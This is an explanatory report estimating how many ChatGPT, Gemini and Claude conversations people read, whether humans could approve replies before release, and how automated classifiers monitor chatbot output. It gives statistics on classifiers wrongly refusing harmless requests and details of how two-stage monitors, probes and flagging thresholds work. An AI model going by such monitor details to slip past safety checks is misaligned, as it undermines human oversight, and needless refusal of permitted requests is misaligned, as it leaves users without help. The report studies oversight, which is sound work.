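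Fry also said that ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many "search-like" queries as Google gets searches, which suggests a higher total. Google said in 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so a fifth would be about 2.7 billion a day, more than ChatGPT's entire official total. The 2025 study classed 24% of messages as seeking information. If Fry meant the same category, ChatGPT would be receiving about 11 billion messages a day. He may well have meant something broader, so 4.4 billion is a reasonable middle figure and 11 billion a high one.

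OpenAI could settle this, because it clearly counts messages. Its *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, gives the share of messages by topic and age group and ranks countries by messages per person. It doesn't give a total, and it leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Google reports usage in different units. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users by October and that Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its APIs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave no figure for daily use of the app.

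The research firm Comscore estimated that in June 2026 ChatGPT received 50% and Gemini 30% of American prompts to seven assistants. If that ratio held worldwide, Gemini would get about 2.6 billion messages a day. This estimate is weak because Comscore covered only one country and didn't disclose its panel size. Claude's traffic is even harder to estimate, because the remaining 20% was split among Claude and four other assistants.

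### Why the units don't convert

Suppose someone plans a holiday in two chats, typing five messages in one and seven in the other, and doesn't come back for a month. That person adds one weekly user, one monthly user, two conversations and twelve messages to the totals. A billion monthly users is therefore a smaller audience than a billion weekly users, because many monthly users may have visited only once.

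API calls correspond even less closely to conversations. A programmer might type one sentence asking a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent might then call the model 50 times, sending much of the same code each time. That one message would add far more tokens than a typical chat message. Dividing Google's 32 billion tokens a minute by the length of a typical chat would therefore give a meaningless estimate of the number of chats.

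### The cost of reading everything

Reading one message and its reply takes about a minute if the reply is a few paragraphs long. At that speed, reading a day's 2.5 billion exchanges would take about 42 million hours. If each reader spent six hours on it every day, with no days off, the company would need about 7 million readers.

At 4.4 billion messages a day, OpenAI would need 12 million readers. Project Lily's contractors reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, and paying every reader at that rate would cost about $3.7 billion a day, or more than $1.3 trillion a year. Lower wages would reduce the cost, but OpenAI would have to recruit more than 12 million people to give its readers weekends and holidays off.

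Reading all of Google's API traffic would take even more people. If a token is three quarters of a word and people read 240 words a minute, 100 million people would have to be reading at every moment. Much of that traffic is text exchanged between software and a model, and perhaps nobody ever reads it.

### How much people could read

The estimate for ChatGPT covers contractors who rate replies and reviewers who look for danger. The headcounts include only people at work on an average day. "Low" and "high" refer to the share of chats that people read, so the low column uses the largest traffic figure.

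| Input or result | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 11 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion disclosed for July 2025; the others estimated from disclosed figures |
| Contractors | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Press reported "hundreds"; exact numbers assumed |
| Conversations per contractor | 20 | 60 | 200 | Assumed |
| Safety reviewers | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | Press reported a "tiny group"; exact numbers assumed |
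| Conversations per safety reviewer | 40 | 100 | 200 | Assumed |
| Messages read in each conversation | 1 | 4 | 10 | Assumed |
| **Conversations opened a day** | 4,800 | 40,000 | 400,000 | Calculated |
| **Messages read a day** | 4,800 | 160,000 | 4 million | Calculated |
| **Share of messages read** | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 27,500 | 1 in 625 | Calculated |

The extremes are unlikely because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The reading pace in the high case is also unrealistic. A contractor who read 200 conversations of ten messages each in six hours would have about 11 seconds per message, which is barely enough to read it, let alone write about it.

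The middle case may be too high as well. It assumes contractors spend six minutes on each conversation, but Project Lily's rating task reportedly involves writing at least twelve explanations for each prompt. If the contractors managed only 20 conversations a day, the share would fall to about 1 in 55,000.

Changing one assumption at a time, with the rest at their middle values, shows which matter most:

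| Assumption | Range tried | Share of messages read | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages read in each conversation | 1 to 10 | 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 11,000 | 10 times |
| Conversations per contractor | 20 to 200 | 1 in 55,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 times |
| Messages a day | 11 billion to 2.5 billion | 1 in 69,000 to 1 in 16,000 | 4.4 times |
| Number of safety reviewers | 20 to 1,000 | 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 8,500 | 4.1 times |
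| Number of contractors | 200 to 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 16,000 | 3.2 times |
| Conversations per safety reviewer | 40 to 200 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 22,000 | 1.5 times |

The estimate depends most on how much of each conversation people read. Press reports include little about this, except that Project Lily's contractors sometimes see whole conversations. The number of contractors, which got most of the attention in September, affects the estimate much less.

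The share of conversations that people read can equal the share of messages they read. If the average conversation has four messages, ChatGPT handles about 1.1 billion conversations a day, and 40,000 of those is again 1 in 27,500. The shares differ when reviewers read only part of a conversation. If they read one message in each conversation they open, the share of conversations opened would be four times the share of messages read.

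The estimate leaves out support staff, engineers who look into faults, lawyers and people who check classifier results. It also counts all chats together, although contractors can't use chats from users who opted out. Including the missing readers would raise the share, but probably not enough to change the overall conclusion. To read even 1% of 4.4 billion messages at one a minute, OpenAI would need about 122,000 readers at work every day. A workforce of that size would be very hard to hide, and reporters who investigated Project Lily found hundreds of people.

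Reading a tiny share of messages can still affect many users. At 40,000 conversations a day, people would open about 14.6 million in a year. If each belonged to a different user, about 1 in 80 of the 1.2 billion weekly users would have a conversation opened that year. So the lawsuit's allegation that outside reviewers read "millions" of conversations could be true even if more than 99.99% of messages go unread.

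The average also hides large differences between users, since safety reviewers mostly open flagged chats.

The evidence for Gemini is too thin for much more than an illustration. The Guardian reported that Google uses "thousands" of raters, but many of them may never see a real user's chat. If 5,000 raters each read 60 real conversations of four messages a day, they would cover about 1 in 2,200 of the 2.6 billion daily messages in the rough estimate above. For Claude, there is no count of messages or readers.

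### Voice assistants

Google did publish the share of audio that people reviewed for an earlier product, Google Assistant. In July 2019 a contractor's leak of more than a thousand Assistant recordings reached the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Google responded that its language experts reviewed about 0.2% of all audio snippets, and that it did not link the snippets to users' accounts. In August 2019, after a similar scandal, Apple said that people reviewed less than 0.2% of requests to Siri.

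These shares are far higher than the middle estimate for ChatGPT. If people read 0.2% of ChatGPT's messages, they would read 8.8 million a day, which would take more than 24,000 readers at one message a minute. An audio snippet often lasts only a few seconds, and a reviewer mostly has to check whether the software transcribed the words correctly. Rating four long replies takes far more time, so the share is probably lower for chatbots.

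In 2019 Google published the share of recordings that people had heard but not the total, so nobody could work out how many recordings they had heard. ChatGPT's users in 2026 have neither the share nor the number. Google's release shows that a company can publish such a figure quickly when it wants to reassure people.

OpenAI's June 2026 analysis of how ChatGPT use changes over time drew on a 0.1% sample of users. A classifier sorted their messages into 53 categories, so the 0.1% figure shows how much data software analysed, not how much people read.

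### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on content moderation, meaning how they find and act on material that breaks the law or their own rules. These reports seem like a promising place to find the number of chats that people read.

According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company's EU report for 2025 covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, ChatGPT Search, custom versions of the chatbot, a developers' forum and the video generator Sora 1. The letter does not give the number of moderators. The report's figures are in accompanying spreadsheets, which cover government orders, complaints from users and others, and action OpenAI took on its own initiative.

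The number of actions OpenAI takes can't be used as a count of the chats people read. A reviewer may open a flagged chat, decide it is a scene from a crime novel and close it without taking any action. When a reviewer finds a serious violation, hides the content and closes the account, OpenAI records two actions for one piece of content. Software can also take action without a reviewer.

The spreadsheets' measure of delay can mislead because OpenAI calculates the figure for a broad category of complaints as the median of its subcategories' medians, ignoring how many complaints each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 complaints with a median of one hour, and another has 10 complaints with a median of 99 hours. The category's figure would be 50 hours, even though OpenAI handled at least 500 of the 1,010 complaints within an hour.

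An outside test in September 2025 suggests that some complaints get no visible response. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an account for a 13-year-old in Ireland to submit 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT replies. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI answered one within two weeks. The answer came after seven days and didn't identify which report it concerned. Someone may still have read the other 19, so the test measures replies to complaints better than human review.

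OpenAI said in its report for 2024 that human agents typically reviewed individual violations that could lead to an account's closure, and that a human agent also handled appeals. The number of closed accounts could therefore give a rough minimum for the amount of human safety review, if OpenAI separated closures that followed human review from automatic ones.

That report had a section on accuracy but gave no error rate for the human agents. OpenAI said its moderation software improved by 42% on an internal test. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines results across many thresholds. A 42% improvement could be a rise from 0.5 to 0.71 or from 0.2 to 0.284, and even the scores themselves would not show how many flags were wrong at the threshold OpenAI used.

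Google also publishes reports under the Act. Its report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini. Even a detailed count of YouTube's moderators would not help estimate how many people read Gemini chats.

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

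It is unclear how much of this will apply to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only part of its EU user base, and that many conversations involve no web search. The EU may or may not designate the chat function separately. They see a case for treating it as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess.

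Designation may not produce a count of reviewers either. The Act requires very large platforms, such as social networks, to report how many moderators they have for each EU language, but this rule doesn't seem to cover search engines. Research access may be more useful. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data to judge whether OpenAI's measures against risks are adequate. Human review is one of those measures, so a researcher could reasonably ask how many flagged chats people open and how long each one waits for review.

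### What a useful disclosure would contain

In an invented example, a provider might report the following for July to December:

- Users held 200 billion conversations, and people opened 7.3 million of them.
- Of these, 5.4 million were for quality review, 1.7 million for safety review and 200,000 for support or repairs.
- An average of 600 reviewers were at work each day.
- Half of the flagged chats waited less than five hours for a reviewer, but one in ten waited more than four days.
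- When a second person rechecked a random sample of safety decisions, the two disagreed in 7% of cases.

The breakdown by purpose matters because a user can opt out of most quality review but not safety review. A median delay is not enough, because a company could report a median of five hours while people in serious danger waited most of a week. Outsiders could use the number of reviewers to check whether the other figures are plausible.

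Error rates are the hardest part to measure. A provider can measure false alarms by recording how many flags its reviewers dismiss, but measuring missed threats requires reading unflagged chats. If 1 message in 100,000 contains a real threat and the classifier catches 90% of them, it misses about one threat per million messages. Reviewers would have to read about 10 million random messages to find ten missed threats, as many as people read in total in two months under the middle estimate. Checking only messages that scored just below the threshold would be less work, but it would miss threats that the classifier scored as harmless. A provider could therefore fairly publish a rough figure for recall, the share of threats caught, as long as it explained the method.

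Providers seldom explain why they don't publish such numbers. In its letter on the EU figures, OpenAI cautions that differences in services, user behaviour and legal duties can make data hard to compare. This is a fair point, because a company that investigates threats thoroughly would open more chats than a careless one, and a headline might make it look more intrusive.

A provider could also argue that details help people evade detection. That is a good reason to keep thresholds secret, and perhaps the number of reviewers who cover each language at night, but not to withhold a six-month total, because a fraudster would learn almost nothing useful from it. Competitors might learn something about spending on quality review from the number of contractors, but the company could round that number. Privacy doesn't justify withholding the total either, since it reveals nothing about any particular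 user.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, still discloses far less than this. OpenAI writes there that its team "may review flagged content" and that it aims to deal with reports "as quickly as possible".

OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report would be an obvious place to publish better figures. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, it will describe how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence and other safety problems, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't listed the measurements it will publish, and Rijo notes that it made no commitment to report account bans or how many chats ChatGPT ends automatically.

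That last number could be large even if people read few of the chats. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when a user seems fixated on violence. A useful report would separate those chats from the ones a person reviewed.

The report's planned subject is community safety, so even a very thorough edition might omit the contractors who rate replies. In the middle estimate, these contractors open three quarters of the conversations that people read.

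## Whether a person could approve each reply before it is shown

OpenAI's contractors and safety reviewers mostly read chats after users have received their replies. To approve replies before release, someone would have to read each one while the user waits. No company could do that for every reply at ChatGPT's present speed and volume, but a company could do it for a small selection of replies. A few services with very few users have had people check every reply.

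### How long one reply takes

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 300-word reply takes about 75 seconds to read, plus the time needed to decide whether to approve it. A reviewer who has to look up a drug dose or test a piece of code would need much longer.

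The model takes only a few seconds to write a reply. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a public comparison of models, listed a delay of 1.95 seconds before GPT-5.5 Instant began its answer. Writing speeds vary, but the DeepSeek V4 Pro model from August 2026 produces about 78 tokens a second, so 300 words (about 400 tokens) take 5 seconds. Adding the two times, the whole reply would be on screen after about 7 seconds, when a person who began reading as the first word appeared would have reached the twentieth word.

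Reasoning models take longer to start answering. On the same leaderboard, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro took 145 seconds to show the first token of its answer. The 75 seconds a reviewer needs to read a 300-word reply would be added to that wait. The reviewer couldn't keep up with the model's reasoning in the meantime, because at 78 tokens a second the model would write about 8,500 words, which would take about 36 minutes to read.

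### How many reviewers would be at work

Some users might accept a wait of 75 seconds. The number of reviewers is a bigger obstacle, and a result from the study of queues called Little's law gives a way to calculate it:

items in progress = arrival rate × time per item

If two customers a minute enter a café and each stays for 30 minutes, there are about 60 customers in the café at any moment.

ChatGPT's last official count was 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second. If the model takes 7 seconds to write each reply, it is writing about 200,000 replies at once. If a person then spends one minute reviewing each reply, about 1.7 million reviewers would have to be working at any moment. At the full 75 seconds per reply, the number rises to 2.2 million. At 4.4 billion messages a day, the middle estimate of current traffic, even one-minute reviews would require 3.1 million reviewers.

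These figures are averages, but traffic varies over the day. If messages arrived for one hour at twice the rate the reviewers could handle, the backlog would take another hour to clear, and the last user in the queue would wait that long for a reply. To avoid this, the company would have to employ enough reviewers for the busiest hour, and many of them would be idle at night.

Review would be even harder to staff in small languages, because a reviewer who reads only English can't check replies in Icelandic. Suppose users of a small language send one message a minute, and each reply takes a minute to review. One reviewer could keep up if messages arrived evenly, but they arrive at random, so the queue would tend to keep growing. With two reviewers, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 seconds before a review starts, but each reviewer is idle half the time. A team of 100,000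 English readers would need only a few hundred spare people to handle the same kind of randomness, because small ups and downs largely cancel out in a large pool. Reviewing would therefore cost far more per reply in small languages.

### Holding a reply, or releasing it in pieces

The simplest scheme is to hold the whole reply until someone approves it. In the 300-word example, the user would see nothing for at least 80 seconds, plus any time in the queue, and then see the whole reply at once.

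Releasing the reply in pieces would let the user start reading sooner. *SentGuard* (2026), a paper on a program that checks replies sentence by sentence, gives formulas for the total delay when a reply has N tokens in M pieces, the model writes v tokens a second, and each check takes D seconds.

- With one check at the end, the total is N/v + D.
- If the model stops for a check after each piece, the total is N/v + M × D.
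- If the model writes the next piece during each check, the total is N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D.

In the last formula, Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next piece. It equals D − (N/M)/v, or zero if the check finishes first.

The average reply in *SentGuard* has 160 tokens split into 16 pieces, and the program takes 36 milliseconds per check. The table applies the same formulas to a human reviewer, assuming that the model writes 78 tokens a second and that the person reads 238 words a minute and needs one extra second per decision.

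| Scheme | Total time with the program | Total time with a person |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 2.1 seconds | 33 seconds |
| The model stops for each check | 2.6 seconds | 48 seconds |
| The model writes during each check | 2.1 seconds | 46 seconds |

When a person does the checking, splitting the reply into pieces makes the whole reply slower, because the reviewer makes 16 decisions instead of one. The first piece would still appear about three seconds after the model starts writing, and the rest would follow at about 155 words a minute. A patient user might accept that. But the company would gain nothing, because someone still has to read every word, and the extra decisions raise the reviewer's time per reply from 31 seconds to 46.

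The reviewer would also have to approve the beginning of a reply without knowing how it ends, and nobody could take the beginning back once the user had read it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for software, where two replies can share a harmless opening even though only one of them becomes harmful.

### Holding only the flagged replies

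A provider could let most replies through and hold only those that a classifier flags. Most users would notice no delay, but the few whose replies were flagged would wait a minute or more and might guess why.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a classifier system on real Claude traffic for a month starting in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. The same share of 2.5 billion daily messages would be 1.25 million. Reading those at a minute each would take about 870 reviewers working at any given time, or about 3,500 people in six-hour shifts, which a large company could hire.

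The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the threshold for flagging traffic. The system has two stages, and the first, which is triggered more easily, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second. If people had to read everything the first stage flagged, the company would need about 95,000 reviewers working at all times.

Even the smaller figure is too low for a general chatbot, because this system checks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Checking for fraud, threats and self-harm would add many more flags. Reviewers would never see the dangerous replies that the classifier missed. If the classifier flagged a reply halfway through, the user would already have the first half, unless the provider had delayed the reply from the start.

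### Letting a person interrupt

A reviewer could instead watch replies as they appear and press a stop button. This hardly works for text, because the model writes about fifteen times as fast as a person reads. If the dangerous part of a 300-word reply starts at word 150, it appears on the user's screen about 2.5 seconds after the reply begins, but the reviewer reaches it after 38 seconds. The provider could slow the stream to reading speed, but every user would then wait over a minute for text that now takes 5 seconds, and each reviewer could still follow only one reply at a time.

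A reviewer has a better chance of checking a reply in time if it is spoken. *A Lingering Question Addressed* points out that silent reading is almost twice as fast as typical speech, so a reviewer with a transcript could read ahead of the voice. If the voice speaks 130 words a minute, the reviewer gains about a fifth of a second with every word and is two seconds ahead after ten words, which is perhaps enough time to react. The caller would notice no delay. This depends on the system having the text before it speaks, and the reviewer still has to read every word, so the number of reviewers doesn't fall. Holding a whole spoken reply for approval would be much worse than holding a written one, because the caller would hear more than a minute of silence and would probably hang up.

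Approving each reply is hardest with agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If a coding agent calls the model 50 times to fix one bug, spending a minute to approve each call adds 50 minutes. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 37 minutes per task on average, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite takes under 2 minutes. The approvals alone would take longer than either average. The reviewer would also need to understand the code.

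It makes more sense to ask the user to approve only steps with serious consequences, such as deleting files or paying a bill. The user already knows what the task is for, and each new user is also a new reviewer, so the provider doesn't have to hire any. But this doesn't protect against a user who wants to do harm.

### Programs that can keep pace

A program can check a reply as fast as the model writes it. Anthropic says classifiers check every user request to its Opus 5 and Fable models. They also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a classifier.

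The first stage of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the chatbot's model already produces as it writes. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running even a small separate model. In training, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless reply. When the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also assesses the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

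Other researchers try to stop a reply before its harmful words appear. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes programs trained to forecast from an unfinished reply whether the rest will be unsafe. The best program averaged an F1 score of 81.9% on tests of replies, and a smaller one missed 3.5% of unsafe replies in a streaming test. Once a program flagged a reply, it could typically block it before the user saw another token.

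The extra computing needed for automated checks has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, which needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. Anthropic says its newer system needs about 1% more.

A human check costs far more than a classifier. At $50 an hour, roughly what Project Lily's contractors reportedly earn, a one-minute approval costs 83 cents. Anthropic charges $25 per million tokens for text written by Claude Opus 5, according to the research group Epoch AI, so a 400-token reply costs about one cent. A person's approval would therefore cost about 80 times as much as the reply, while a classifier that adds 1% to the reply's cost would add about a hundredth of a cent.

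Programs also block harmless requests. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, the 2025 system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. The newer system refused 0.05% of requests, including some it was right to refuse, so the share it wrongly refused is lower. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of requests.

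Classifiers that cover more subjects intervene more often. According to early data from Anthropic, reported by Tech Jack Solutions, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 switched the user to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure doesn't separate false alarms from correct detections. Anthropic says it is working to reduce the false alarms. Switching models makes them less of a nuisance, because a student with an innocent biology question usually still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

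### Facebook's M

In August 2015, Facebook launched M, an assistant in its Messenger app that relied on both software and people. M could book appointments, order flowers and deal with customer service. Fortune (2015) reported that David Marcus, the head of Messenger, described it as artificial intelligence "trained and supervised by people". Contractors oversaw every request, according to Social Media Today. Software handled each request first, and people took over when it got stuck.

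Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported that "a few dozen" of these contractors served a few hundred users. If that meant 30 contractors for 300 users, Messenger's 700 million users would have needed 70 million contractors at the same ratio. Marcus expected to employ only "thousands", because Facebook hoped the software would learn from the contractors and take over most of their work.

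M didn't learn enough, and people ended up handling more than 70% of requests. By April 2017 it had only about 10,000 test users. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) reports that the company said it had learned from the project what people expected of an assistant.

M's contractors often did the task themselves, which takes far longer than approving a reply, so the ratio overstates the staff needed for approval alone. M showed that a company can put people into a live chat, but it had few users, and people who ask for a restaurant table or flowers don't expect the job to be done in two seconds.

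### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 the health company Nolla began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a service that starts at $4.99 a month, with three stages of physician review. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the details:

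1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each recommendation before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. For about the next 500, physicians review prescriptions that the AI has already issued.
3. After that, the oversight becomes less rigorous.

Only the first stage requires approval before release. It is easy to staff because there are only 100 patients, and at five minutes each, the reviews would take a little over eight hours in total. Patients can wait for approval because acne rarely gets much worse within a few hours. The physician's task is also narrow, because the AI prescribes only topical treatments, such as creams, and passes anything else to Nolla's clinicians. A ChatGPT reviewer might have to check a tax answer, a poem and advice about chest pain within three minutes.

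If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, the monthly fee of $4.99 pays for about two minutes of it, which suggests why the company would want the first stage to end.

According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests handled by Legion, another company in Utah's programme, before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy. ChatGPT receives that many messages in less than a hundredth of a second. Legion can move to the next stage only if the physician agrees with the AI on more than 98% of the requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy. If they agree with the AI on more than 99% of those, the company moves to monthly random samples.

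These early checks can make a difference. A third company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals in the first five months. They disagreed with the other 9%, far too many to pass Legion's test. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Physician approval also didn't settle the dispute over the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

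### Checks that an outsider can make

Anyone with a stopwatch can test whether a person approves chatbot replies before they are shown. The test is to ask a fast model, with reasoning turned off, for 300 words and time when the first and last words appear. If the full reply arrives within ten seconds, it came too quickly for a person to have read it first.

Epoch AI ran a more demanding version of this test while studying how models handle long prompts. It sent the models passages from old books, told them to answer only "OK", and measured how long the first text took to arrive. With about 50,000 tokens of input, GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.34 seconds. A person would need more than two and a half hours to read that much, so nobody read the prompts before the models answered.

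A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the model may be reasoning. Epoch AI also suspects that queues and routing between machines caused much of the variation in its measurements. A fast reply doesn't rule out someone reading the chat the next day. A provider could also hold one reply in 100,000 for approval, and someone who ran a few hundred tests would probably not notice.

Another check is to download an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a well-equipped laptop, disconnect the laptop from the internet, and ask for something harmful, such as a letter threatening a neighbour. If the model refuses, the refusal comes from its training, because no reviewer or outside filter can intervene. OpenAI's own tests found that the larger gpt-oss-120b mostly avoided unsafe output, which suggests that refusals will be common. But the test doesn't show how much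 human rating went into the training, whether the newer models behind ChatGPT work the same way, or whether anyone reads the chats on OpenAI's servers.

Developers who use Claude can also look for the code that marks a classifier's refusal. The response also includes the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing tool, explains that the tool can retry the request on another Claude model and record which model answered. A change of model can help explain a sudden change of style that a user might take for a human stepping in. However, the codes are Anthropic's own disclosure, and they don't show whether a person later opened the chat.
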